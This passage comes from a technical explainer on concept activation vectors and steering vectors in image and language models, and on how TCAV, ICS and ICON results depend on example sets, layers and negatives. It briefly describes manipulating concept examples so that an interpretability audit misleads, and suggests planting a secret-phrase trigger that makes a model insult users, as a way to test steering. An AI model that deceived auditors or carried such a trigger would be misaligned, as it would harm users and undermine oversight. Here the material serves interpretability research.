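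To measure causal effects in photographs that can't be repainted, Goyal and colleagues also trained a conditional variational autoencoder, an image generator that takes a concept label as one of its inputs. They used it to make pairs of images that differed only in that label. For the 99 and 1 percent versions, the estimated effects were 0.59 for the bars and 0.65 for the pasted objects, close to the true 0.58 and 0.69. A variant that started from real images was much less reliable, giving 0.04 for bars when the true effect was 0.39. The generator also learns from the same unbalanced pictures as the classifier. If it adds a car whenever it generates a bicycle, the measured effect of bicycles will include that of cars. White's smile vector had the same flaw, since it also made faces look more female.

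### Significant scores without any correlation

Schrouff and colleagues repeated the bar experiment with colour and orientation independent, so a correlation between the two in the images cannot explain the results. Their three-layer network classified the orientation correctly in 99.97 percent of the training images and every test image. Yet linear classifiers could predict the colour from its activations, and colour was significant in two of the three layers under TCAV's test. A colour that seemed to favour one orientation in the first two layers seemed to count against it in the third.

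The slopes for colour were smaller than those for orientation. Perfect accuracy shows that colour never changed the network's answer, but colour could still have influenced the logit, so the slopes may have been correct. Their consistent sign did not justify the conclusion that the concept matters. Goyal and colleagues saw no such problem in their own balanced images, so it probably depends on the particular network and layer.

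Schrouff and colleagues also found that the scores of irrelevant concepts tended to jump between 0 and 1 when they retrained the CAV, instead of staying near 0.5. One would expect this when the gradient is similar for every image, as it is in the layer just before the output.

Their remedy is integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). It replaces the slope at one point with an average over a path, and multiplies this average by the distance travelled in the concept's direction. With a for the image's activations, a′ for those of a baseline such as a black picture, v for the CAV and h for the network's output, the score is

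ICS = ((a − a′) · v) × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt

The first factor measures how much more of the concept the image has than the baseline. The integral is the average slope in the concept's direction as t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image).

The formula is much simpler if the baseline is the image itself with some of the concept subtracted, a′ = a − λv. The score is then h(a) − h(a − λv), the drop in output from subtracting λ units of the concept direction. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.99 probability of being a zebra. If subtracting "stripes" lowers this to 0.40 and subtracting "red" lowers it to 0.98, the ICS scores are 0.59 and 0.01. TCAV would probably count both equally, as one positive result each. This version of ICS steers with a negative strength and uses the change in output as the score, so it is much closer to a steering experiment than TCAV's slope is.

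To test ICS on more realistic pictures, Schrouff and colleagues used BAM, a dataset that Yang (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. Each picture shows an object cut from one photograph and pasted onto a scene from another, such as a dog in a bedroom. The ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene are balanced so that the object doesn't help predict the scene. One network learns to classify the object and another learns to classify the scene. The concept "dog" should therefore affect the first network's predictions but not the second's, even though both receive the same pictures.

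Schrouff and colleagues took the concept's score in the network that needs it and subtracted its highest score in the network that doesn't. Ideally, TCAV would give 1 in the network that needs the concept and 0.5 in the other, a difference of 0.5. The actual differences varied widely because the irrelevant scores were often 0 or 1. ICS gave irrelevant concepts scores near zero and relevant ones positive scores, for both the bars and BAM.

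ICS needs good CAVs, which require many examples. When Schrouff and colleagues reduced the number of bar images from 30 per activation to one for every ten activations, the ICS difference between relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45 to 15 percent. Even one image for every ten activations would mean about 10,000 images per concept in the layer of 100,352 activations described earlier. On BAM, some ICS differences were below 0.1 percent until the researchers added flipped and recoloured copies to the concept sets.

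Schrouff and colleagues also applied both scores to a network's "basketball" class. The ball, jersey, floor and hoop all had TCAV scores of 1, while gender scored 0.85 and race 0.91. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for gender and race were no different from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. The right answer is unknown here, and the researchers warn that the result doesn't prove that the network is unbiased. But it is a reason to be careful with findings such as TCAV's link between women and aprons, because a high TCAV score could come from an influence too small to change any prediction.

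### Striped triangles

ICS corrects for the size of an effect, but it relies on the same CAV as TCAV. If the "red" direction also encodes "triangle", subtracting it will lower the output of a network that detects triangles. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called Elements to study this kind of entanglement. Each image contains several small shapes, and researchers can choose the colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position of each. The network must detect combinations, such as a striped triangle, so detecting stripes on one shape and a triangle elsewhere isn't enough.

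Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks, each on a version of Elements that differed only in how the colour red was associated with triangles. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept trained on different examples.

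CAVs for colours that exclude each other also often pointed in partly opposite directions. A CAV for "red" therefore also means "not blue" and "not green". This makes sense for a network that has to pick one colour per shape, but a reader who sees a high score for "red" may not think of the other colours.

The association changed the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers of the first network. In the second network, red scored high too. Yet the second network correctly classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the 5,000-image test set. Nicolson and colleagues infer that it was unlikely to be using red, and that the similarity between the CAVs had produced a misleading score.

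That inference is plausible, but the accuracy alone doesn't establish it. Every red shape in the second dataset is a triangle, so a network could use shape to recognise blue and green triangles and rely partly on colour for red ones without making a mistake. A stricter test would be to show the network striped red squares, which it never saw in training. If it classified them as striped triangles, the high score for red would have been right. Goyal and colleagues' repainted bars are stronger evidence on this point, because repainting breaks the link between colour and class.

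Experiments with Elements also showed that TCAV can give contradictory results in different layers. Linear classifiers could identify the shapes from every layer with more than 93 percent accuracy, so a researcher might choose any layer for TCAV. For the class "solid red squares", however, "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The negative influence makes sense, since a cross is not a square. Results were also inconsistent across layers in ResNet-50, which was trained on ordinary photographs. "Striped" seemed to favour tigers and leopards in a layer near the output but had no clear influence in earlier layers, although its classifiers were over 96 percent accurate in all of these layers.

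Nicolson and colleagues measured how often this happens. If s is the share of layers in which a concept scores higher than random CAVs do, their consistency score is

S = |2(s − 0.5)|

The score for agreement between layers is 1 when all layers agree on whether the concept helps or hurts, and 0 when they are evenly split. If one of five layers disagrees with the rest, the score is 0.6. The average over 16 concepts and 6 classes was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50. Random results from five layers would average about 0.38, so the layers mostly agree. But 23 percent of the scores for Elements and 14 percent of those for ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. A study that uses one layer can't detect this disagreement. Nicolson and colleagues also argue mathematically that CAVs from different layers can hardly ever be equivalent,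 and they recommend testing several layers.

The last experiment concerned position. When the example stripes were all on the left side of the image, the CAV came to mean "stripes on the left". Rearranging the CAV into the layer's original grid showed this. The parts of the CAV on the right of the grid had lengths close to zero, so whatever happened there could hardly affect the TCAV score.

A CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. This can mislead a researcher whose examples share a layout, but it also allows a new test of whether a network responds to a concept only in certain locations. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect striped triangles only when they appeared on the left of the image. As expected, CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while those for the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. They also checked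 a melanoma classifier for the same problems and found that the choice of negative set changed what its CAVs represented.

### Dividing the credit between correlated concepts

In all these tests, TCAV examined one concept at a time. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that this is the underlying mistake. If a network relies on a person's sex, and income is correlated with sex in the data used to examine the network, income will also appear important when tested separately. Their method considers all the concepts together and measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains, given the others and the class label.

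ICON uses partial least squares, a statistical method that finds a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts this pair from the data and looks for the next one. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by weight. It assigns the top concept all the variation that concept can explain, and each later concept only what it can explain of the variation still left. Suppose sex alone explains 40 percent of the variation in one combination and income alone explains 10 percent, all of it shared with sex. Testing each concept separately would give 40 and 10 percent, while ICON gives 40 and 0. ICON reports the variation that no concept explains as a remainder, so the shares in each layer add up to 100 percent.

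When two concepts overlap, no statistical method can determine from the overlap alone which one the layer represents. ICON attributes the overlap to the stronger concept. This reduces false alarms but may hide a weaker concept that the network uses.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on ToyBrains, a simulator that draws simple pictures from 16 adjustable attributes. Only 15 of the 100 concepts in their pool influenced the networks' activations. By changing the attributes one at a time, they measured each concept's true share of the variation in a layer. They scored each method's error as the distance between its estimated shares and the true ones, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement. Two layers before the output, ICON's average error was 0.34, while the best of seven other methods, including linear probes and two kinds of CAV, had an error of 0.52. One layer later, the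 errors were 0.22 and 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

These errors are still large, and the comparison favors ICON because the true answer is a share of variation, which is what ICON estimates. The results for irrelevant concepts are more informative. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's estimates grew by a factor of 1.2 at most.

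In a second experiment, Rane and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions. They pasted the outline of a microscope lens into some of the melanoma pictures and trained ten networks, with the lens in 0 to 90 percent of those pictures. As that share increased, ICON's estimate for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43 percent. They then examined the network trained without the lens, using test pictures in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON's estimate for the lens in the last two layers was always below 1 percent, while the probe's was as high as 12 percent. This network can't have learned to use the lens as a shortcut, because the lens wasn't in its training pictures, though the lens might still affect its output by accident.

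Another experiment used a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex, while a probe also pointed to several health-related concepts. Retraining the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated reduced its accuracy to 53 percent, as expected if it had relied mainly on sex.

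ICON also assumes that concepts are linear, and it can't name a concept that nobody has labelled. It measures how much of a layer's variation a concept explains, which in the inner layers may differ from the concept's effect on the output. Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through the layers, because a concept that fades before the output is probably not used, and confirming the result with a separate test. They suggest that ICON's directions might also cause fewer side effects in steering, but leave this for future work.

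### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

Text is harder to edit than a picture of a bar, because no program can reliably change one concept in a paragraph and leave the others alone. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) therefore paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, but nothing else. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five other people rated each of the resulting 15,089 texts from one to five stars. In 99 percent of the edits, a majority of raters agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

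Abraham and colleagues used the same logic as the experiment with repainted bars. They trained language models to predict the star rating, then ran the original and edited reviews through them. The difference between the two outputs is the true effect of the edit on that model. For BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 1.84 in the human ratings. The same change in service raised BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars but the human ratings by only 0.98, so an accurate explanation of BERT should report 1.42.

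They tested how well TCAV and five other methods could predict these effects for individual reviews. As a baseline, they looked for another customer's review with the desired combination of opinions, such as bad food and good decor, and used the model's output for that review in place of its output for the edited one. This baseline captured both the direction and the size of the effects better than almost every other method, including TCAV.

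The comparison was not quite fair to TCAV. Abraham and colleagues adapted it to return the slope of each star rating's output along the CAV. That slope is the same whether an edit turns praise for the food into a complaint or removes all mention of food, whereas the baseline uses information about which change to predict. Slopes also have no natural scale, so TCAV was bound to do poorly at estimating the size of an effect.

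Lack of information can't be the whole explanation, however. Iterative nullspace projection, the removal method that Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing, also uses linear classifiers and has no more information than TCAV, yet it tied for first place on the measure that considers only an effect's direction. On these reviews, then, an intervention predicted the direction of the model's response better than a slope did. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that iterative nullspace projection removes too much, but that matters less here because this measure ignores the size of the change.

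Other researchers have since reused the reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses 19,684 training pairs based on the human edits. It also tests pairs made by sampling a second review with the right combination of opinions, a method similar to the winning baseline. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* adapts the task to text-generating models by adding a prompt after each review that leads the model to choose a positive or negative adjective.

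Concept directions appear to have been tested this way less often in language models than in image classifiers. Abraham and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier comparisons of explanation methods had used only synthetic, simplified data, and that CEBaB was, as far as they knew, the first large benchmark of its kind with natural text. There are also smaller experiments with planted properties, such as those by Ravichander and colleagues and by Ravfogel and colleagues described earlier.

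CEBaB tests predictions about a rating, so steering vectors, which are added to a model to change the text it writes, need a different test. Elements suggests one design. Researchers could train one small language model on text in which French passages are always about men and another on text in which language and gender are independent, then compute a French vector in each. They would know beforehand that only the first vector should change the characters' gender. Researchers could also plant a behaviour in a model, such as insulting the user after a secret phrase, and check whether a direction found from ordinary examples controls it.

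## What happens when the examples that define a concept change

To find a direction for stripes, a researcher has to choose which striped pictures to collect and what to compare them with. Suppose that stripes add (1, 0) to a layer's two activations and grass adds (0, 1). One researcher collects striped pictures, mostly of zebras, and 80 percent of them also show grass. She compares them with pictures without stripes, 20 percent of which show grass. The difference of means is (1, 0.8) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6), which is about 31 degrees away from pure stripes. A second researcher collects mostly striped fabrics and compares them with unstriped landscapes. Grass appears in 20 percent of his striped pictures and 80 percent of his comparison pictures, so he gets (1, −0.6). Both label their vector "stripes", but the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.47.

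Neither researcher would notice a problem from classifier accuracy. Along the first vector, striped pictures score 1 or 1.6, depending on whether they show grass, and the others score 0 or 0.6. Along the second, striped pictures score 1 or 0.4, and the others score 0 or −0.6. With a suitable threshold, each vector perfectly separates striped pictures from the rest, even on the other researcher's pictures.

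The two researchers can still get opposite TCAV scores. For example, suppose a class's logit rises by 1 for each unit of stripes and by 2 for each unit of grass. The logit's slope is then 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 along the first vector and 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 along the second. If the gradient is the same for every image, the first researcher gets a TCAV score of 1 and the second gets 0, even though stripes raise the logit.

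The negative set matters as much as the concept set. If the first researcher kept her zebras but chose negatives that showed grass 80 percent of the time, her vector would be (1, 0), with no grass in it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and give formulas for how a difference of means depends on both sets. If v is the vector, its average and its covariance over repeated draws of examples are

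E[v] = μ₊ − μ₋

Cov(v) = Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the sources of the positive and negative examples, Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how widely single examples scatter around those averages, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples. The vector's covariance shrinks as the sets grow, but its average does not depend on their size. Collecting more pictures from the same source therefore makes the vector more repeatable but does not remove the influence of the grass.

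### The same concepts learned from two datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the source of the examples matters for real photographs. They kept the network fixed, using a ResNet-18 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, and took examples from two of the collections that make up Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 fairly common concepts, they trained one classifier on each collection, using activations from the layer before the output, and compared the two CAVs.

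The table shows five of these concepts, which the researchers picked at random, and the averages for all 32. AUC is the same measure as AUROC earlier, given here as a percentage, so guessing would score 50.

| Concept | Cosine between the CAVs | AUC, Pascal | AUC, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.024 | 82.8 | 92.6 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| Box | 0.086 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
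| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| Average of 32 | 0.087 | 88.1 | 92.0 |

(Ramaswamy and colleagues give the average cosine as 0.078 in their text.) The layer has 512 activations, and in that many dimensions about 95 percent of random pairs of directions have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09. Four of the five pairs in the table fall in this range. By this measure, the "rock" directions from the two collections are no closer to each other than random directions would be, though both classifiers detect rocks fairly well.

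Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the difference comes from what the two collections contain. Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A bed classifier trained on Pascal can therefore use fur and faces as clues, just as the first researcher's classifier used grass.

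Sampling noise may account for some of the gap. A concept that appears in 1 percent of Pascal's images would give the classifier only about 60 positive training examples for 512 weights. Comparing CAVs trained on two halves of ADE20k would show how much vectors differ when the dataset stays the same. Testing the ADE20k classifiers on Pascal's images would also help, because the stripes example shows that two quite different vectors can classify every image the same way. Without these comparisons, the low cosines are strong evidence that the vectors aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence that the change of dataset is the only cause.

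The same change of dataset affected the labels of single filters. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection on 123 neurons with each dataset and report that 60 of them received very different labels (their appendix counts 69). Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the usual threshold for both of their labels, which suggests that most of them were not simply responding to two concepts.

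Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of concept labels to the network's predictions. For hockey arenas, the concepts with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For cornfields, Pascal's list included dogs. The fit can only use concepts labeled in the dataset, so it returns the best ones available even if none matches the class well. "Plaything" is obviously wrong as an explanation of how a network recognizes a hockey arena, but a wrong concept that sounded reasonable would be much harder to catch.

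### Two negative sets for a melanoma classifier

Doctors who check a mole for melanoma look for features such as irregular streaks or irregular blood vessels. In 2023, Yan and others used CAVs for such features in work on making skin cancer classifiers more trustworthy. Their data were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a similar network. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognize melanoma, and it reached an AUC of 0.91. For each concept, they took 70 example images from a collection in which experts had labelled each feature as regular, irregular or absent.

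Classifiers for the medical concepts reached only 50 to 65 percent accuracy when the negative set was random skin images, where guessing would give 50 percent. Nicolson and colleagues then used only images without the concept as negatives, which raised accuracy to 60 to 75 percent. Classifiers for three features unrelated to the disease (dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture) reached 80 to 90 percent.

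Accuracy improved with the "absent" negatives, but the CAVs for opposite concepts were often the most similar pairs. One would expect them to point in roughly opposite directions, or at least to be less alike than CAVs for unrelated features. The CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 to the one for irregular vessels and zero or less to the CAVs for all other concepts. The pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that it arose because the two concepts shared a negative set.

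A small calculation supports this. Let P be the change in activations when vessels are visible at all, and R the further change when they are regular, with −R for irregular ones. Relative to images without visible vessels, the two differences of means are P + R and P − R. If P and R are perpendicular, the cosine between these vectors is

(|P|² − |R|²) / (|P|² + |R|²)

which is positive whenever P is longer than R. Both CAVs then mostly represent visible vessels, and "regular" and "irregular" are secondary. Chance adds to the similarity, because the same 70 or so negative images contribute the same sampling error to both vectors. Contrasting regular with irregular vessels directly would cancel P and leave 2R. This is a relative CAV, and it would answer the question that the labels "regular" and "irregular" seem to ask.

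Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful TCAV scores. The random negatives gave classifiers that were too inaccurate, and the "absent" negatives gave vectors that did not seem to match their labels. Yet the scores looked good. Irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, many scores agreed across layers, and the two negative sets gave broadly similar results. A researcher who checked only the scores would probably have reported that the network reasons like a dermatologist. This is a good reason to check similarities between CAVs before interpreting their scores, especially for concepts that should be opposites.

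### What more random examples can fix

When the negatives are random pictures, a user can at least draw more of them cheaply. The result of Wenkmann and Garreau mentioned earlier, that doubling their number halves the variance of the CAV, comes from a theorem about this situation. They hold the concept set fixed, let the number N of random examples grow, and show that

√N (v_N − v_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

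where v_N is the CAV computed with N random examples and v_∞ is the vector it approaches. They measure variance by adding up the variances of all the numbers in the CAV. Since this total falls as 1/N, ten times as many random examples leave a tenth of the variance, and the typical error shrinks by a factor of about 3. The proof covers logistic regression, with similar results for support vector machines and for the difference of means.

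The variance of each image's slope falls at the same rate, but the borderline images described earlier can keep the TCAV score unstable. Suppose one of them has a slope of 0.01 along v_∞, and its measured slope varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 when 100 random examples are used. The sign is positive in about 54 percent of runs. With 10,000 random examples the standard deviation is 0.01 and the sign is positive in 84 percent of runs, and with a million it is almost always positive. If an image's slope along v_∞ is exactly zero, the sign depends only on the error and keeps varying between runs, however many random examples are used.

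Using more images of the class doesn't necessarily make the TCAV score more stable. Every image is scored with the same CAV, so one error in its direction can flip many borderline images together. If a fifth of the images are borderline and have similar gradients, the score can jump by 0.2 between runs, whether the class has 50 images or 5,000.

Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to spread the random examples over several runs therefore applies only to TCAV scores. Each run makes an independent error, so the variance of the average score is inversely proportional to the number of runs. In one experiment, they divided 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs, and the variance fell as the number of runs rose. Someone who needs a stable vector, for steering or for removing a bias, should instead put all the random examples into one run and use the difference of means. In Wenkmann and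 Garreau's tests on tabular data, the difference of means gave the least variable vectors for a given amount of computing. They also cite Schmalwasser and others, who measured it as about 46 times faster than training a classifier.

The theorem leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical Broden concept has about 50 examples. The covariance formula of Schnoor and colleagues implies that, if positive and negative examples scatter equally widely, increasing the random examples from 50 to 500 reduces the total variance by only 45 percent. Adding even more random examples cannot reduce it by more than half, because the other half comes from the 50 concept examples. A user who reuses the same concept examples in every run will not see this part of the variance.

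A stable vector can still be biased. If the two researchers in the stripes example each drew a million pictures from their usual sources, their vectors would settle at (1, 0.6) and (1, −0.6). Each researcher would get the same TCAV score on every run, but they would still disagree with each other.

Someone who wants a particular result can also exploit this dependence. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that altered concept examples can make an irrelevant concept look important under TCAV, or an important one look irrelevant. The network stays the same, so checking it would not uncover the manipulation. An auditor given a company's TCAV result would also need to inspect the examples, and preferably repeat the test with independently collected ones.

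### Artefacts in contrast pairs

The two texts in a language model's contrast pair can differ in ways unrelated to the concept, although these pairs look less vulnerable because both texts can share a topic and even a question. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and how the prompt frames the task. If the positive texts are consistently longer, for example, averaging more pairs will not cancel the difference, and the steering vector will partly represent length. The paper gives these differences as a reason to build contrasts more carefully, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributes to existing vectors.

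The effect of answer format is the easiest to work out. As noted earlier, the final letter in the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues cancels out only if "A" is the matching answer about half the time. Let b be the vector for the behaviour, and L the difference between the activations for "A" and "B". If a share p of the positive texts ends in "A", the difference of means is

b + (2p − 1) L

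When p is 60 percent, the vector contains 0.2 L. If L is perpendicular to b and five times as long, this small imbalance turns the steering vector 45 degrees away from the behaviour. Adding the vector would then make the model favour "A" regardless of the question, and some of the resulting answers would count as successes on a test set with the same imbalance.

A set of questions can have "A" and "B" as the matching answer equally often and still be unbalanced in what those answers mean. In the corrigibility question described earlier, the matching answer meant "yes". If that were true of most questions in the set, the vector would contain a general tendency to agree. To avoid this, the researcher would have to include questions for which the corrigible answer is "no". White used the same kind of balancing for smiles and gender.

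Changing the format of the contrast pairs may also change the vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the pairs for the same behaviours. The prompts varied in whether they included the answer, whether they began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether they contained five worked examples of the behaviour. These choices give eight combinations, but a question with no answer, instruction or examples provides no contrast, so it was excluded.

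Braun computed vectors for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, usually from 250 pairs each, and tested them all with the same prompt format. The seven prompt types gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but their average steering effects were similar. A behaviour that was easy to steer with a vector from one prompt type also tended to be easy to steer with vectors from the others.

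Before comparing prompt types, Braun checked how much a vector changes with the sample. Using one prompt type, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each behaviour and compared it with vectors from smaller subsets. For most behaviours, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures somewhat overstate how stable the vectors are, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. Even if the differences were pure noise with no common direction, a vector from 100 of the pairs would have a cosine of about 0.45 with the reference vector. If the noise in each pair is independent, a cosine of 0.9 with 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two separate samples of 100, or 0.89 between vectors from two separate samples of 250.

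Sampling noise is therefore modest for most behaviours at the sample size Braun used, at least with that prompt type. The comparison of prompt types shows that the vector also depends on how the researcher writes the prompts. A researcher who uses only one type will still get nearly the same vector each time, and may take this as a sign that it represents the behaviour.

### Why similar steering doesn't settle the matter

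Braun's result that seven different vectors work about equally well may make their low similarities seem harmless. The stripes example shows how different vectors can have the same effect. Suppose that an output depends only on the first coordinate, stripes, and not on the second, grass. Adding (1, 0.6) or (1, −0.6) then changes the output in the same way, because both vectors contain one unit of stripes.

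The second coordinate still changes, in opposite directions. An experiment that measures only stripes can't detect this. Braun's test also measures only the intended behaviour: how much steering shifts the model's preference between two given answers. It can show that the seven vectors share something useful, but not whether one also makes the model more formal and another makes it more agreeable. Vectors that differ also don't always perform equally well, as Li and colleagues' comparison of probe weights with the difference of means showed.

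A very low cosine also limits how much two vectors can share. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each consist of the same shared part plus a remainder, and the shared part and both remainders are all perpendicular to one another. The cosine of the two vectors is then the square of the shared part's length. Ramaswamy and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.08 between datasets, which would make the shared part only 0.28 long. To add one unit of it, a researcher would need a steering strength of about 3.5, and would also add 3.4 units of the remainder. If the model responds to the remainder, the side effects could be larger than the intended effect. Even if it doesn't, such a large step may push the activations outside their normal range.

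The problem is more serious for explanations, because a wrong TCAV score is harder to notice than a bad steering vector. A researcher who steers a model can read its output and discard a vector that doesn't work. Researchers have no similar way to check whether a TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes was due to stripes, except in experiments where the answer is already known.

Low similarity is therefore a bigger problem for explanation than for steering, though it doesn't prove an explanation wrong. Two vectors can differ only in ways that don't affect the model's output for the class, and their TCAV scores will then agree. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not their TCAV scores, so their result doesn't show how many conclusions about classes would have changed. Comparing the scores from several independently collected concept sets would be a more direct test. Agreement would still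 be inconclusive if the sets shared a bias, such as grass in every collection of zebra images. In the melanoma case, the scores agreed even though Nicolson and colleagues trusted neither set of vectors.

Steering vectors often generalize poorly to prompts unlike those used to compute them, according to a 2024 study by Tan and others that Braun cites. An artefact that is harmless in one prompt format may matter in another, so a vector that works well on multiple-choice questions needs a separate test on ordinary conversations.

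### Repairs for image datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend taking concept examples from a dataset similar to the one on which the network was trained. To measure how suitable a dataset is, they propose retraining only the network's last layer on the dataset's images to reproduce the original network's predictions, then checking how often it does. The retrained layer can use all the activations, while a concept-based explanation can use only the labelled concepts, so the layer's accuracy is a rough upper limit for the explanation's.

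For the scene classifier, this limit was 63.7 percent on Pascal and 75.7 percent on ADE20k, so ADE20k is the better match, but still a poor one. For a bird classifier with test pictures from its own dataset, the limit was 89.3 percent. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their advice is hard to follow, because few large datasets have concept labels.

Matching the training data also preserves its correlations. If the network learned to recognize zebras from pictures of the savannah, a well-matched concept set will show stripes on grass, and the CAV will combine the two. White's method instead balances the examples, deliberately departing from natural frequencies. Matching makes sense for finding out which features the network normally encounters together, but balancing is better for attributing an effect to stripes alone, provided that the researcher knows about the grass and can find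 enough striped pictures without it.

Some biases in the example images are easy to remove without new pictures. In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the image, apparently because the borders in the examples tended to be there. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the example images horizontally and vertically. After this, the classifiers for dark borders, dark corners and rulers were more accurate, and their TCAV scores were significant in more layers. However, the CAV for dark borders remained lopsided, and rulers still seemed to make a melanoma diagnosis more likely in one layer and less likely in another.

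Wenkmann and Garreau describe another approach, by Soni and others (2020), which adds small disturbances to the concept examples during training to make the CAV more stable. This helps when the vector depends on accidental details of a few pictures, but it would not help with grass, which remains in the pictures after any small disturbance.

### Repairs for contrast pairs

Braun compared seven types of training prompt in language models, partly to find out whether changing the prompts would make steering more reliable. The types performed about equally well on average, which gives little evidence that richer prompts help, even though an instruction and several examples specify a behaviour more fully than one answer letter does.

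Wang and colleagues instead try to make the two sides of the contrast match. They want vectors that steer from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each prompt asks the model to guess a word from a list of clues. The clues for "bank" might be money, finance, teller and account, while those for "treasury" might be money, finance, bonds and reserve. Both prompts have the same form and share some clues, so the difference between their activations should come mainly from the clues they don't share.

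OpenAI's language model GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters remove about three quarters of the list pairs. The first removes clues that give the answer away and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. In the second, GPT-4o checks that the clues fit the right words. The third removes pairs that a linear probe can't separate well enough, and the fourth removes near-duplicates.

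The length rule directly removes one of the artefacts that Wang and colleagues list. The probe filter is less useful for removing artefacts, because any consistent difference, including an unwanted one, makes two lists easy to separate. The design also leaves in some unwanted content. "Teller" belongs to "bank" in this contrast, but it also suggests a building with a counter, and "bonds" suggests a government. The vector from "treasury" to "bank" therefore probably contains a shift from public to private finance.

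Averaging over several contrasts can reduce this. Wang and colleagues averaged vectors that lead to "bank" from several words, including "lender" and "brokerage". The average also steered the model away from "mortgage", which they had not used to build it. In the stripes example, averaging (1, 0.6) and (1, −0.6) gives (1, 0) because the two sets have opposite biases. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the sets share, so the contrasts need to differ in as many irrelevant ways as possible.

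Wang and colleagues tested their single-word vectors on unfinished sentences. GPT-4o rated the completions from 0 to 2 for how clearly they shifted toward the target word. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 1.28 for sentences that already suggested the target, 0.66 for sentences about the source word and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. The vectors hardly affected fluency on unrelated sentences. A simpler vector, computed by subtracting one word's input embedding from the other's, averaged only 0.43 on sentences that already suggested the target and reduced fluency much more.

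These results suggest that the vectors are fairly specific, since they had little effect where they weren't supposed to. But the simpler vector uses no contrast prompts, so its failure doesn't show how much the matching and filtering contributed. A test of that would compare the filtered lists with ordinary, unmatched prompts for the same word pairs, and measure changes in length, formality and topic as well as in the target word.

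## Changing behaviour by adding a concept direction

Researchers can test a concept's effect more directly than with TCAV's slope by adding the direction to the activations, running the rest of the network and comparing the outputs. Language-model researchers do this routinely. It has been less common in image classifiers, where it has mainly been used to explain predictions and remove biases.

### Steps along a CAV in image classifiers

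Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replace TCAV's slope with a step of fixed size. Their method, robust CAV (RCAV), scales the CAV v to length 1, adds it to an image's activations a with strength α, and records the change in the probability of the class:

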